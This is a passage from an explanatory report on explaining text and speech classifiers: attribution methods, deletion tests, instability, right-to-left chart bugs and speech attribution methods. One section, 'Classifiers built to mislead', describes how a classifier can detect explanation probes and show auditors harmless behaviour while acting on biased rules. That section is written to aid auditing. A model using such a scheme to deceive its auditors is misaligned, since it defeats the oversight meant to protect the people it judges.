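To apply this to "Shipment Friday", let s and r go from 0 (word absent) to 1 (present), and suppose the score between the four known points is 0.10 + 0.30s + 0.05r + 0.30sr. Along the straight line, s and r both equal α. The gradient for "shipment" is 0.30 + 0.30α, which averages 0.45, and the gradient for "Friday" is 0.05 + 0.30α, which averages 0.20. These averages match the Shapley values. The two methods can also disagree. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, where the first goes from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients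 gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

Integrated gradients usually requires 20 to 300 gradient calculations, far fewer than sampling methods tend to need. The method assumes that the baseline is neutral, and its path from the baseline to the input passes through intermediate embeddings that don't correspond to any text.

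| Method | "Shipment" | "Friday" | Sum | Classifier runs for 200 different words | Needs the network's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one word | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 201 | No |
| LIME (weight halves per missing word) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Often thousands | No |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 | About 10⁶⁰; sampling in practice | No |
| Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 20 to 300, with gradients | Yes |

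Researchers once hoped to explain a network's decisions simply by reading its attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word while processing the others. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that the weights don't explain predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this depends on what one expects of an explanation. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how an attention map might give "the" a large weight and "hate" a small one. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes attention-based explanations as "simple but often unreliable" and treats methods based on gradients or perturbation as stronger options.

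### Edits that flip the label, and similar past cases

A counterfactual edit is the smallest change in wording that changes a text's label. If replacing "in cash" with "by invoice" changed the customs call's label from "smuggling arrangements" to "ordinary freight", the investigator would know, without interpreting any numbers, that the form of payment was decisive.

The main weakness of explaining a label by the smallest edit that flips it is that a text often has several such edits. If the classifier labels a message as smuggling when its score is 0.50 or above, deleting either word of "Shipment Friday" flips the label. An investigator who saw only the edit that removes "Friday" might conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the day of the week. Software should therefore show a few different edits.

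A language model can write more natural edits, but it may not change the meaning enough. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that a model told to reverse a negative review may replace "terrible" with "poor" instead of "great". They forbid the model from replacing the important words with synonyms.

Explanation by example shows the investigator texts from the training data that are similar to the one she is reading, along with their labels. She might see three earlier calls about tiles and seals that investigators had confirmed as smuggling. Experienced analysts can make good use of such cases, and may notice that one has the wrong label.

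The software usually selects similar training texts by finding those with the closest embeddings, but it doesn't show the investigator which property made them close. Three earlier calls could come up because they mention seals or because they open with the same greeting. The closest texts also may not be the ones that most affected the classifier's training. Influence functions are meant to find those by estimating how the score would change if developers retrained the classifier without a given example, but the estimates can be poor for large networks. In intelligence work, the most relevant earlier call may also belong to a case the analyst has no permission to see.

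### Testing whether the highlighted words mattered

Attributions can be plausible without being faithful, so asking people whether the highlights look sensible doesn't settle the matter. The usual test deletes the highlighted words and measures how far the score falls, then keeps only those words and measures the fall again. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) is one of many studies to use the resulting pair of measures:

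comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the highlighted words alone)

A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In the version of the customs call where the greeting was largely responsible for the 0.81, two methods could highlight different words.

| Highlighted words | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
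|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cash", "container" | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| "Can you hear me?" | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The second explanation does much better on the test. The test needs no human judgement, and an agency can run it on its own calls.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports such tests on 100 texts, using a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters. LIME, Kernel SHAP and a variant, S1-SHAP, all did better than removing one word at a time, as the example of "cash" and "money" would suggest. They also beat random highlighting. Tests should include this comparison because deleting enough words at random will eventually lower most scores.

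None of the three methods was best throughout. The study also deleted words one by one, from most to least important, and averaged the resulting scores, so a lower average means the top words mattered more. On the task of recognising medical emergencies, S1-SHAP scored 0.180, LIME 0.194 and Kernel SHAP 0.211. S1-SHAP's sufficiency was −0.124, meaning the highlighted words alone made the model more certain than the whole text did. On another task, where the model was only moderately confident, Kernel SHAP and LIME scored slightly better on comprehensiveness.

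Scores close to 0 or 1 complicate these comparisons. If deleting a word lowers a probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the probability barely changes, but the odds fall from 999:1 to 99:1. The study therefore also reports changes in log-odds, and an agency whose classifier often gives scores near 0 or 1 should do the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues had a deeper objection to deletion tests, which is that a score may fall because the deleted words mattered or because the network has never seen text with words missing. They found no experiment that could tell whether a bad result came from the explanation, the network or the deletion itself, so they argued from mathematical properties instead. Deletion tests also favour LIME and SHAP, because both methods learn from the same kind of altered text that the tests use. A good result is better evidence of how the classifier handles text with missing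 words than of how it handled the original call.

### Disagreement and instability

Two methods run on the same call often disagree about which features mattered most. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. Rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The survey also cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable requirements, so better engineering won't remove the disagreement entirely.

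Much of the difference between explanations comes from choices that the user never sees. The methods differ in what they substitute for a missing word, which baseline they start from and which variants they count as near the original text. "Shipment" came first under every method in the two-word example, but its share varied from 0.45 to 0.60 even though every calculation was correct. An agency should at least settle on one method and one set of settings, so that two investigators looking at the same call see the same highlights.

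Several methods may pick out the same words only because they share the same assumptions, so their agreement may not show that an explanation is correct. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for features inside a language model, rather than for words, by comparing them with the effects of changing those features directly. Methods that agreed with one another were not reliably closer to the measured effects. The attributions located sentiment that the researchers had inserted much better than chance, but failed to locate sentiment they had deleted.

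LIME can explain the same decision differently from one run to the next, because each run draws new random variants of the text. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations and argues that users shouldn't overlook them. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, since distant variants get little weight. Mihaila and colleagues agree with the critics and list at least five later attempts to stabilise LIME, including versions that use fixed variants and versions that repeat the sampling until the chosen words stop changing.

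If the linear model is typically off by 0.1 and each word is present in half the variants, the random error in a word's weight is roughly 0.2/√N, where N is the number of variants. That is 0.02 with 100 variants and 0.003 with 5,000. "Cash", at +0.30, will stay at the top either way. With 100 variants, words with weights of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily change order between runs, and most words in a long call have small weights.

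Averages can hide how much LIME's explanations change from run to run. Mihaila and colleagues ran LIME with 30 different random seeds, and its average score on film reviews varied by only ±0.003. But they averaged over 50 reviews, so the explanation of any one review may have changed much more. Fixing the random seed gives the investigator the same highlights every time, which makes the explanation more reliable but no more faithful.

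### Replacing broken text with fluent text

Deleting words can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond oddly to the fragment. LIME-LLM keeps LIME's linear model but has a language model rewrite words instead of deleting them. For each variant, the software chooses which words to keep unchanged, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrites the rest. Half of the 20 variants for each text are meant to keep the original label, and the other half to push the classifier towards a different one.

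Mihaila and colleagues tested this on 150 short texts: 50 film reviews, 50 hateful or offensive posts and 50 ungrammatical sentences. People had marked the words that justified each label. The score below is the chance that a method ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
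| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three, even against integrated gradients, which has access to the network. Its lead over integrated gradients is small for film reviews and depends on the language model. When GPT-4.1 wrote the variants, the figure for reviews fell to 0.578. On another measure, which rewards picking out only the marked words, integrated gradients did better on the reviews and the offensive posts.

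LIME did very poorly, scoring 0.255. Mihaila and colleagues say this is because deleting words from an ungrammatical sentence doesn't reveal why it was ungrammatical. That would explain a score of about 0.5, but a score of 0.255 means LIME ranked the marked words near the bottom, so there was probably another cause.

The larger problem is that the test measures plausibility. Mihaila and colleagues call the results "fidelity", but they compared the explanations with people's judgements, not with the classifier's behaviour. If the classifier had learned to rely on the greeting, a faithful explanation would score badly. They also kept only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, whereas analysts most need explanations for mistakes. Their software is more likely to blank out words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, which could bring the results closer to people's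 judgements regardless of how the classifier behaved. Fluent variants are a sensible way to avoid broken text, but this experiment doesn't show that they make explanations more faithful.

Using a language model also creates practical problems. An older method, LLiMe, had a language model paraphrase whole texts, and it failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hateful and offensive posts. The researchers suspect that safety filters blocked the paraphrases. LIME-LLM had this problem less, but an agency that wants variants of calls about smuggling or violence should expect some refusals. The agency would also need to run the model on its own computers, since it could hardly send intercepted calls to an outside company.

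### Classifiers built to mislead

Broken text creates a security risk as well. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that hide their real reasons from both methods. They exploited the fact that the variants LIME and SHAP create look different from real data, so a program can learn to recognise them:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

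Here f is a biased classifier and ψ is a harmless one. Real people get decisions from f, but the explanation method mostly receives outputs from ψ, so its explanations describe harmless behaviour.

The experiments used tabular data about people and places, not text. The biased classifiers based their decisions only on race or, for loans, only on gender. The table shows how often the attack made some other feature look most important.

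| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' risk of reoffending | 100% | 84% |
| Violent crime in US communities | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants' credit | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the harmless classifier used two irrelevant features instead of one, the attack displaced race in only 67% of the reoffending cases and 71% of the crime cases. Slack and colleagues credit SHAP's rule that attributions must add up, which spreads them over several features when no single one stands out. The classifiers disguised against SHAP also made the same decision as the biased ones in only 75 to 91% of cases, while those disguised against LIME did so in every case.

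The attack would probably also work on text, because "container Friday half" is easy to distinguish from a real sentence. A customs agency has little to fear from a classifier its own staff trained, but it has more reason to be careful with one it rents from a company, particularly if the contract requires the company to pass an explanation test. Fluent variants should be harder for a rigged classifier to recognise as test inputs. The agency could also write its own test cases, for example by changing only the speakers' nationality in realistic calls and comparing the scores directly.

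### Displaying explanations in right-to-left languages

Even a faithful explanation is useless if nobody can read it. Arabic, Persian, Urdu and Hebrew are written from right to left, and in all but Hebrew, letters join and change shape within a word. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) found that the usual SHAP and LIME charts printed words in these languages backwards and often broke them into separate letters. The attributions were correct, but a linguist couldn't tell which words they belonged to.

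The fault was in Matplotlib, the library that draws the charts. Many programmers worked around it by joining and reordering the letters before passing them to Matplotlib. In June 2026 a new version began to do this itself, so programs that still contain the workaround now have their text reversed a second time, with no error message.

Zia and Malik had software read 200 printed words in each language and measured the share of characters it got wrong. They also tested their own package, SHAP-RTL, which draws the labels separately. It gave the same results with both versions.

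| Language | Old version | Old, with workaround | New version | New, with workaround | SHAP-RTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Persian | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Hebrew | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Urdu | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.36 |

The remaining errors in Urdu and Hebrew come mostly from the reading software, which made about as many errors on large, correctly drawn words. The study shows that the labels became readable by software, but it had no human readers and so doesn't test whether linguists understood the explanations better. SHAP-RTL also keeps the bars and arrows running from left to right, and it draws each label as an image, so users can't search its text.

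For an agency with Arabic or Persian linguists, the most worrying figures are those for the new version with the old workaround, because a routine software update could make every chart unreadable. An investigator who doesn't know the script wouldn't notice, so someone who reads the language should check a few charts after each update.

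## Explaining a speech classifier from the sound

In the customs investigator's chain, language identification and voice comparison work on the sound, before there is a transcript to highlight. Other classifiers assign a label, such as a spoken command or an emotion, directly to a recording. The perturbation methods for text also work on sound, but deciding what counts as a part is harder for a recording than for a text.

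Text divides into words, but a speech classifier often receives 16,000 measurements of air pressure a second, or about 3 million for the customs call. Altering one measurement barely changes the classifier's output, because neighbouring measurements carry nearly the same information. Larger units have no obvious boundaries, since speakers run words together and a brief silence can fall within a word as well as between words.

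Sound also carries several kinds of information at once. *Explainability for Speech Models* (Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) lists time, intensity and frequency, which listeners perceive roughly as the order, loudness and pitch of sounds. In Russian, "The container has arrived" and "Has the container arrived?" can have the same words in the same order and differ only in the pitch of the voice. Highlighting "arrived" would not show whether the classifier had responded to the word or to how the caller said it.

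Some cues are present throughout an utterance. A man's voice is recognisable in almost every word he speaks, so if the software silences one second, the rest is enough to identify him and the score hardly changes. The same problem arose with "cash" and "money", but here there are hundreds of interchangeable clues instead of two.

### Three forms of the same recording

Software can attribute a classifier's decision to any of three versions of the input. The **waveform** is the series of air-pressure measurements. A **spectrogram** divides the recording into short frames, often about 25 milliseconds long, and shows how much energy each frame has at each frequency. It looks like a picture, with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. A **learned embedding** is the output of a neural network's first layers, usually a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds or so of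 sound.

| Input | Values per second | What an attribution can show |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 16,000 | When something mattered |
| Spectrogram | 4,000, with 80 frequency bands and 50 frames | When, and at which frequencies |
| Learned embedding | About 50 lists of numbers | When, and which learned features |

Fucci and colleagues advise explaining a speech model in terms of every dimension of the input it receives. Attributions to a spectrogram can show whether a particular frequency mattered. Some researchers have instead explained spectrogram-based models using the waveform, which cannot show this. In one study that Fucci and colleagues cite, a model that classified speakers by gender relied most on low frequencies, where the pitch of a voice lies. But reading a spectrogram takes training that few customs investigators have.

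The numbers in a learned embedding mean nothing to an analyst, but engineers can use attributions to them. Li, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Models via Interpretability*, trained a classifier to recognise speakers from two embeddings, one representing the voice and one meant to represent only what the person said. SHAP attributed 18.8% of the evidence to the second embedding. Adding noise to the numbers that contributed this evidence cut its share to zero, while the word error rate rose only from 2.11% to 2.30%. However, they measured the improvement with the same kind of SHAP score they had used to choose where to add the noise. An independent attempt to recognise the speakers would be better evidence that the embedding no longer identified them.

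### Silencing one word at a time

The simplest way to get readable units is to borrow them from the transcript. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, do this in four steps:

1. Align the transcript with the audio, so that every word has a start and end time. If there is no transcript, speech recognition software supplies one.
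2. Silence one word by setting its stretch of the waveform to zero.
3. Run the classifier on the altered recording.
4. Record how far the probability of the label has fallen, restore the word and go on to the next.

The fall is the word's attribution, just as when software removes one word from a text, but this classifier never receives the transcript.

The example comes from a set of recorded commands for household devices. The classifier labels each command with an action, an object and a location. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", it correctly predicted "increase", "heat" and "bedroom". The table shows how much each label's probability fell when the software silenced each word.

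| Silenced word | Action: "increase" | Object: "heat" | Location: "bedroom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.250 | 0 | 0.002 |
| up | 0.545 | 0 | 0.006 |
| the | 0.260 | 0 | 0.087 |
| bedroom | 0.139 | 0.014 | 0.997 |
| heat | 0.021 | 0.550 | 0.323 |

The largest number in each column is for the word a person would expect, and Pastor and colleagues conclude that the classifier can be trusted for this prediction. That conclusion is a little generous, because silencing "the" lowered the probability of "increase" by 0.26, slightly more than silencing "turn" did, although "the" has nothing to do with raising the temperature. The sudden gap in the sound may have affected the prediction, or the silenced segment may have included the end of "up".

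Averaging the attributions over many recordings gives a global explanation. The classifier correctly linked the word "pause" to the action "deactivate", but also linked it to "decrease", which suggests a mistake that developers could look for in the training data.

Pastor and colleagues tested the method on English commands, on Italian requests with 60 possible intents, and on acted conversations with emotion labels. They scored the explanations by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the same deletion measures as for text, and compared the scores with those of random attributions. Better explanations have higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency.

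| Task | Test recordings | Comprehensiveness | Random | Sufficiency | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands: action | 3,793 | 0.619 | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.474 |
| Commands: object | 3,793 | 0.623 | 0.246 | 0.083 | 0.444 |
| Commands: location | 3,793 | 0.465 | 0.195 | 0.065 | 0.339 |
| Italian intents | 1,441 | 0.693 | 0.324 | 0.164 | 0.557 |
| Emotions | 942 | 0.508 | 0.273 | 0.311 | 0.450 |

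The word-level attributions beat random ones on every task. They did worst on sufficiency for emotions, where keeping only the highlighted words lowered the probability by 0.311. Anger or sadness is probably expressed across the whole sentence, so a few words don't convey enough of it. As with deletion tests for text, some of the drop may also come from the gaps left by the removed words.

Pastor and colleagues also acknowledge that silencing one word at a time misses words that act together, and that word-level explanations may not be much use for classifiers that identify a language or a speaker, the first two stages of the customs chain. The method suits a classifier that bases its decisions on what people say, so it is most useful when an agency skips transcription to save time or to keep the speaker's tone.

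They also judged for themselves whether the explanations were plausible, and left a user study for later.

Speech recognition errors can also affect the explanation. Suppose a classifier that works from the sound scores the customs call highly because of the date, but the speech recognition software mislabels that segment "nineteenth". The attribution would highlight the right segment with the wrong word attached. The investigator's screen should therefore let her play each highlighted segment.

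### Changing pitch, speed and background noise

A classifier may also respond to how somebody speaks, or to the quality of the line. Pastor and colleagues test this by editing the whole recording. They raise or lower the pitch, speed up or slow down the speech, and add white noise or reverberation, the echo of a room. The attribution for a feature p is the original probability minus the average over the edited versions:

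r(p) = f(y = k | x) − (1/n) Σ f(y = k | x̃)

Here x̃ is an edited recording, n is the number of edits, and f(y = k | x) is the probability the classifier gives to label k for the original recording x. The next table gives the average fall in probability over the household commands.

| Edit | Action | Object | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower pitch | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Higher pitch | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
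| Faster speech | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Slower speech | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Reverberation | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Background noise | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

These numbers don't mean the same thing as the word scores. If adding noise lowers a probability by 0.59, the classifier would be unreliable on a noisy line, but quietness wasn't necessarily the reason for the label. The rows are also hard to compare, because the size of each fall depends on how much noise the researchers added or how far they changed the pitch.

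For an analyst, this can still be more useful than a list of highlighted words, and she doesn't need to read a spectrogram to use it. If adding a little noise to part of the customs call changes its label from Russian to another language, she knows not to rely on the language label for the calls with the worst sound. If raising the pitch changes an emotion classifier's output from "neutral" to "angry", the agency should check whether the classifier treats women and men differently.

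### Tracing a transcribed word back to the sound

Speech recognition and translation are harder to explain than classification because the output is a series of words instead of one label. Most current systems produce one token at a time, and each token depends on the sound and on the tokens before it. A recogniser that has just output "twenty" may output "years" next partly because "twenty years" is a common phrase.

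Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, therefore explain each token twice, once by the sound and once by the earlier text. SPES stands for Spectrogram Perturbation for Explainable Speech-to-text Generation. For the sound, it works like this:

1. Divide the spectrogram into irregular patches of similar energy, using a technique for finding the outlines of objects in photographs. SPES does this at three sizes, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second for short recordings.
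2. Blank about half the patches at random, by setting them to the recording's average energy.
3. Measure how much the model's probabilities for the next token change.
4. Repeat 20,000 times, and give each point of the spectrogram the average change over the runs that blanked it.

The models in these experiments were trained with some patches of the audio blanked, so the altered recordings were closer to their training data than "movie bad" is to a text classifier's. To score the earlier text, SPES blanks random tokens 2,000 times. It then puts the audio and text scores on one scale.

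The change in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible tokens:

KL(P, Q) = Σᵥ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

P holds the probabilities for the original recording, Q those for the altered one, and v runs over the vocabulary. For the date in the customs call, the recogniser gave "nineteenth" 0.51, "twelfth" 0.42 and "twentieth" 0.07. If blanking a patch left "nineteenth" at 0.51 but swapped the other two probabilities, a method that used only the chosen word's score would give the patch zero. The divergence would be 0.63 (with natural logarithms), because the patch was helping the recogniser to tell the other two dates apart.

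To test SPES, Fucci and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring parts of the spectrogram, 5% at a time, and measured how much speech recognition and translation worsened. If an explanation has found the parts the model relies on, errors should rise quickly. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. They compared SPES with blanking single points at random and with Bubble Noise, an older method that covers the spectrogram in noise except for some oval holes.

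| Method | Word error rate after deletion (higher is better) | BLEU after deletion, English to German (lower is better) | Size of the recognition explanation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPES | 92.5 | 2.3 | 29.7 |
| Blanking single points | 71.4 | 8.8 | 47.9 |
| Bubble Noise | 65.0 | 10.9 | 36.9 |

Bubble Noise is slow, so it had only 1,000 runs, but SPES still did better when it was also limited to 1,000. When the researchers replaced the divergence with the change in the chosen token's probability, the translation score rose from 2.3 to 4.8. However, the main comparison lacks a random-deletion baseline.

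The explanations were also consistent with phonetics. High scores fell mostly while the speaker was saying the word. For "so", the scores were high above 4,000 hertz, where the hiss of an *s* lies, and for "no" they peaked around 300 hertz, where an *n* has most of its energy. The researchers did this analysis themselves and had no ordinary users judge the maps.

The scores for earlier text may matter more to an investigator than the map. Tokens with only scattered support in the sound were often punctuation marks or words such as "years" that tend to follow a number. A closing bracket depended on the opening one, and a question mark on "what". If a name or an amount in the customs transcript depended mainly on the words before it, the recogniser might have predicted it from context, and she would have good reason to play that part of the recording. The word could still be right, and strong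 support in the sound doesn't guarantee that a word is correct.

SPES takes a lot of computation. If each run took a hundredth of a second, 20,000 runs would take more than three minutes for a single sentence, and the time needed grows with the square of the recording's length. Running it on all 432 calls would be impractical, but the investigator might use it on one disputed sentence. A recogniser's own attention weights take much less computation to obtain, but *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) concludes that they provide only half an explanation.

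For the misheard date, the investigator wants to know why the recogniser output "nineteenth" rather than "twelfth". *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) applies such contrastive explanations to speech-to-text models. An ordinary map for *devyatnadtsatogo* might highlight the entire word, whereas a contrastive map should highlight only the opening syllables, because *dvenadtsatogo* has the same ending, *-nadtsatogo*. A linguist could then play that half-second and decide which date was spoken.

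### Explanations to listen to

An analyst who can't read a spectrogram can still listen to one. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, turn the important part of a recording back into sound. Their method, L-MAC, trains a second neural network, the decoder, to produce a mask M that keeps some parts of the spectrogram X and removes the rest. Training minimises

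λᵢₙ × L(f(M ⊙ X), y) − λₒᵤₜ × L(f((1 − M) ⊙ X), y) + R(M)

L is the classifier's error, y is the label it originally assigned, and ⊙ multiplies each point by its mask value. The first term rewards the decoder when the classifier gives the part the decoder kept the same label, and the second when the classifier no longer gives that label to the part the decoder removed. R(M) keeps the mask small, and the two λs set the balance between the terms. Because y is the classifier's own label rather than the correct one, the method can also explain mistakes.

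A spectrogram lacks phase, the precise timing of the sound waves. L-MAC takes the phase from the original recording, so the analyst hears a stripped-down version of the call itself.

Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on 50 kinds of everyday sound. In the test closest to police recordings, they mixed in a person's speech, about half as strong as the target sound. They then gave the classifier only the part that each method had kept.

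| Method | Average loss of confidence | Same label as before | Share of spectrogram kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 2.7% | 83% | 5% |
| GradCAM | 13.5% | 73% | 22% |
| Integrated gradients | 25.7% | 25% | Under 1% |
| SHAP | 26.1% | 16% | 1% |

GradCAM, a gradient method from image recognition, kept four times as much of the spectrogram as L-MAC and still did worse, so L-MAC's lead over it is convincing. The comparison with SHAP and integrated gradients is less fair because they kept so little of the spectrogram that the classifier had almost no input. L-MAC also had an advantage because it was trained on almost exactly what the test measures.

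In a further check that avoids this problem, the researchers replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. L-MAC's explanations soon changed, as they should when a classifier loses what it has learned. GradCAM's stayed almost the same, which means its maps depended more on the recording than on what the classifier had learned.

Fifteen people who knew the predicted label then rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation's sound matched it, so the ratings measure plausibility. On five mixed recordings, L-MAC averaged 64.0 and Listen-to-Interpret, an older listenable method, averaged 50.8. A setting meant to make L-MAC sound more natural raised its rating to 66.7 but made its explanations less faithful. In tests on mixed sounds, the share that preserved the label fell from 81% to 70%.

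None of this shows how well listenable explanations work on speech. A dog's bark is recognizable by itself, but the part of a phone call that identifies the language as Russian might be scattered vowels that make no sense alone. An earlier experiment with spoken digits did find that people interpreted audible explanations more easily than visual ones. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) extends listenable explanations to classifiers that can use labels they were never trained on, and *Listening with Attention* (2026) extends them to audio transformers, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, as a guide.

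### Whether the highlights repeat

Attribution methods for sound, like those for text, can give very different explanations of the same decision. *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (Markert, Parracone and colleagues, 2022) compared three of them on a recogniser that describes each moment of sound with 26 numbers. For the sentence "it has been mentioned but the article is not mine", a plain gradient method highlighted the lowest and highest of the 26, while a method that traces the output back through the network's layers highlighted the lowest ten. SHAP spread its scores evenly over all 26 but concentrated them at certain times. Markert and colleagues preferred the second method, partly for its speed, but they had no correct explanation to check any of the three against.

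A more basic test is whether a single method gives consistent results. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) ran this test on wav2vec2 in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. Wav2vec2 is a network that first learns general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. Developers then fine-tune it (train it further) on a labelled task. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned it nine times for each task on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training.

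The three tasks were to classify a speaker's gender, identity and intent. The first two used 12,040 recordings from 40 people. The third used the same household commands as Pastor and colleagues, again with separate labels for action, object and location. All nine versions did extremely well.

| Task | Accuracy | Agreement on all recordings | Agreement where at least one version was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
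| Gender | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.356 |
| Speaker | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.677 |
| Intent: action | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.520 |
| Intent: object | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.602 |
| Intent: location | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.591 |

The agreement figures are values of Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Since the nine versions started from the same network, learned from the same data and gave nearly the same answers, the researchers assumed that all nine relied on similar parts of each recording. A reliable attribution method should then highlight similar parts for all nine.

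They tried four methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and feature ablation, which removes one piece at a time. Each could attribute the decision to the waveform, the spectrogram or the learned embedding. For every recording, they took the 20% of pieces with the highest attributions in each version and measured how many two versions shared:

overlap = |Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| / |Aᵢ|

Aᵢ is the set of top pieces for version i. Nine versions make 36 pairs. A four-second command has 200 pieces of 20 milliseconds, so each version's top set has 40 pieces. An overlap of 0.5 means that two top sets share 20 pieces, while two sets chosen at random would share about eight.

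Most overlaps were below 0.6. LIME was usually barely above chance. Integrated gradients was generally the best method, but it didn't exceed 0.5 on most tasks. Its one good result was for gender with the learned embedding, where the median was about 0.7, though the pairs varied widely. The choice of method generally mattered more than the choice of input.

Adding up the attributions to give one score per word didn't help, although it should have smoothed out small differences. No combination of method and condition passed 0.6 on the intent tasks.

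When the software silenced whole words from the start, as in Pastor and colleagues' method, overlap rose sharply for the intent tasks, most of all for action and object. It also no longer depended much on the form of the input. Shen and colleagues consider only these results acceptable. For gender and speaker identity, no combination was consistently reliable.

They attribute this to the small size of the pieces. Removing 10 milliseconds of sound barely changes the score, and the neighbouring pieces contain much the same information. The attributions therefore differ so little that noise determines which pieces reach the top 20%. Adding up the noisy scores afterwards doesn't recover the missing information.

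Silencing "bedroom" removes everything in the recording that identifies the room, so the score falls sharply in all nine versions. The top 20% of a five-word command is a single word, and the versions are unlikely to differ on which one. But a speaker's voice is in all five words. If silencing any one of them lowers the probability from 0.999 to about 0.998, the ranking of the words depends on differences too small to be meaningful.

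The overlap may also be low because the nine versions used different clues, since several clues would each be enough to recognise a voice. In that case, nine different explanations could all be faithful. The moderate agreement on difficult recordings suggests that the versions weren't identical, and Shen and colleagues mention redundant clues. But explanations from integrated gradients agreed much better than those from LIME on the same versions and recordings, so at least some of LIME's disagreement must come from LIME itself.

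The study measures reliability but doesn't test faithfulness. A method that always highlighted the loudest fifth of a recording would have a perfect overlap of 1 and reveal nothing about the classifier. GradCAM showed a similar problem in Paissan and colleagues' check, where its maps stayed the same even after the classifier's training was erased. Word silencing has passed tests of both reliability and faithfulness on the household commands, though in separate studies and with short, clear recordings.

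### A coloured spectrogram on the investigator's screen

Suppose the investigator's software identifies the caller as probably a known freight agent and shows a spectrogram with an orange patch at 41 seconds. If the supplier retrained the same network on the same recordings, the new version might identify the same man but put the patch at 70 seconds. In that case, the patch is no evidence about the caller, and the investigator should leave it out of the case file, even though it seems to show exactly when something in his voice identified him.

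She could ask the supplier how much the highlights overlap between training runs, and how much overlap would be expected by chance. The supplier would need several versions of the classifier to find out, but the agency would need only the figures. Shen and colleagues tested standard methods, so their results don't show how repeatable SPES or L-MAC would be. A supplier that uses either should run the same test.

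If the classifier decides by what people say, whole words are the safest units to show her. In Shen and colleagues' tests, explanations calculated for whole words from the start were less detailed but repeatable, while those calculated for smaller pieces and then grouped into words were unreliable. Fucci and colleagues still advise starting with the smallest pieces and grouping them afterwards. They have a legitimate worry that starting with words forces human categories on a model that may use shorter or longer stretches of sound.

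That loss of detail can hide a serious fault. If most of the smuggling calls in the training data came from one phone line with a faint hum, a classifier that works on sound could learn to associate the hum with smuggling. Silencing one word at a time would leave most of the hum in place, so every word would get a score near zero. The developers would find the fault faster by filtering out the hum, running the classifier again and comparing its new score with the original.

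## Explaining voice comparison with named traits

The investigator's software has identified the caller as probably a known freight agent. It did this by comparing the call with an earlier recording of him, a task known as speaker verification, which has three steps:

1. A neural network turns each recording into a voice embedding, often about 200 numbers long. In training, it learns to give recordings of one person similar embeddings and recordings of different people dissimilar ones.
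2. The software calculates how similar the two embeddings are, usually as score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|). Here a · b multiplies the embeddings number by number and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The highest possible score is 1.
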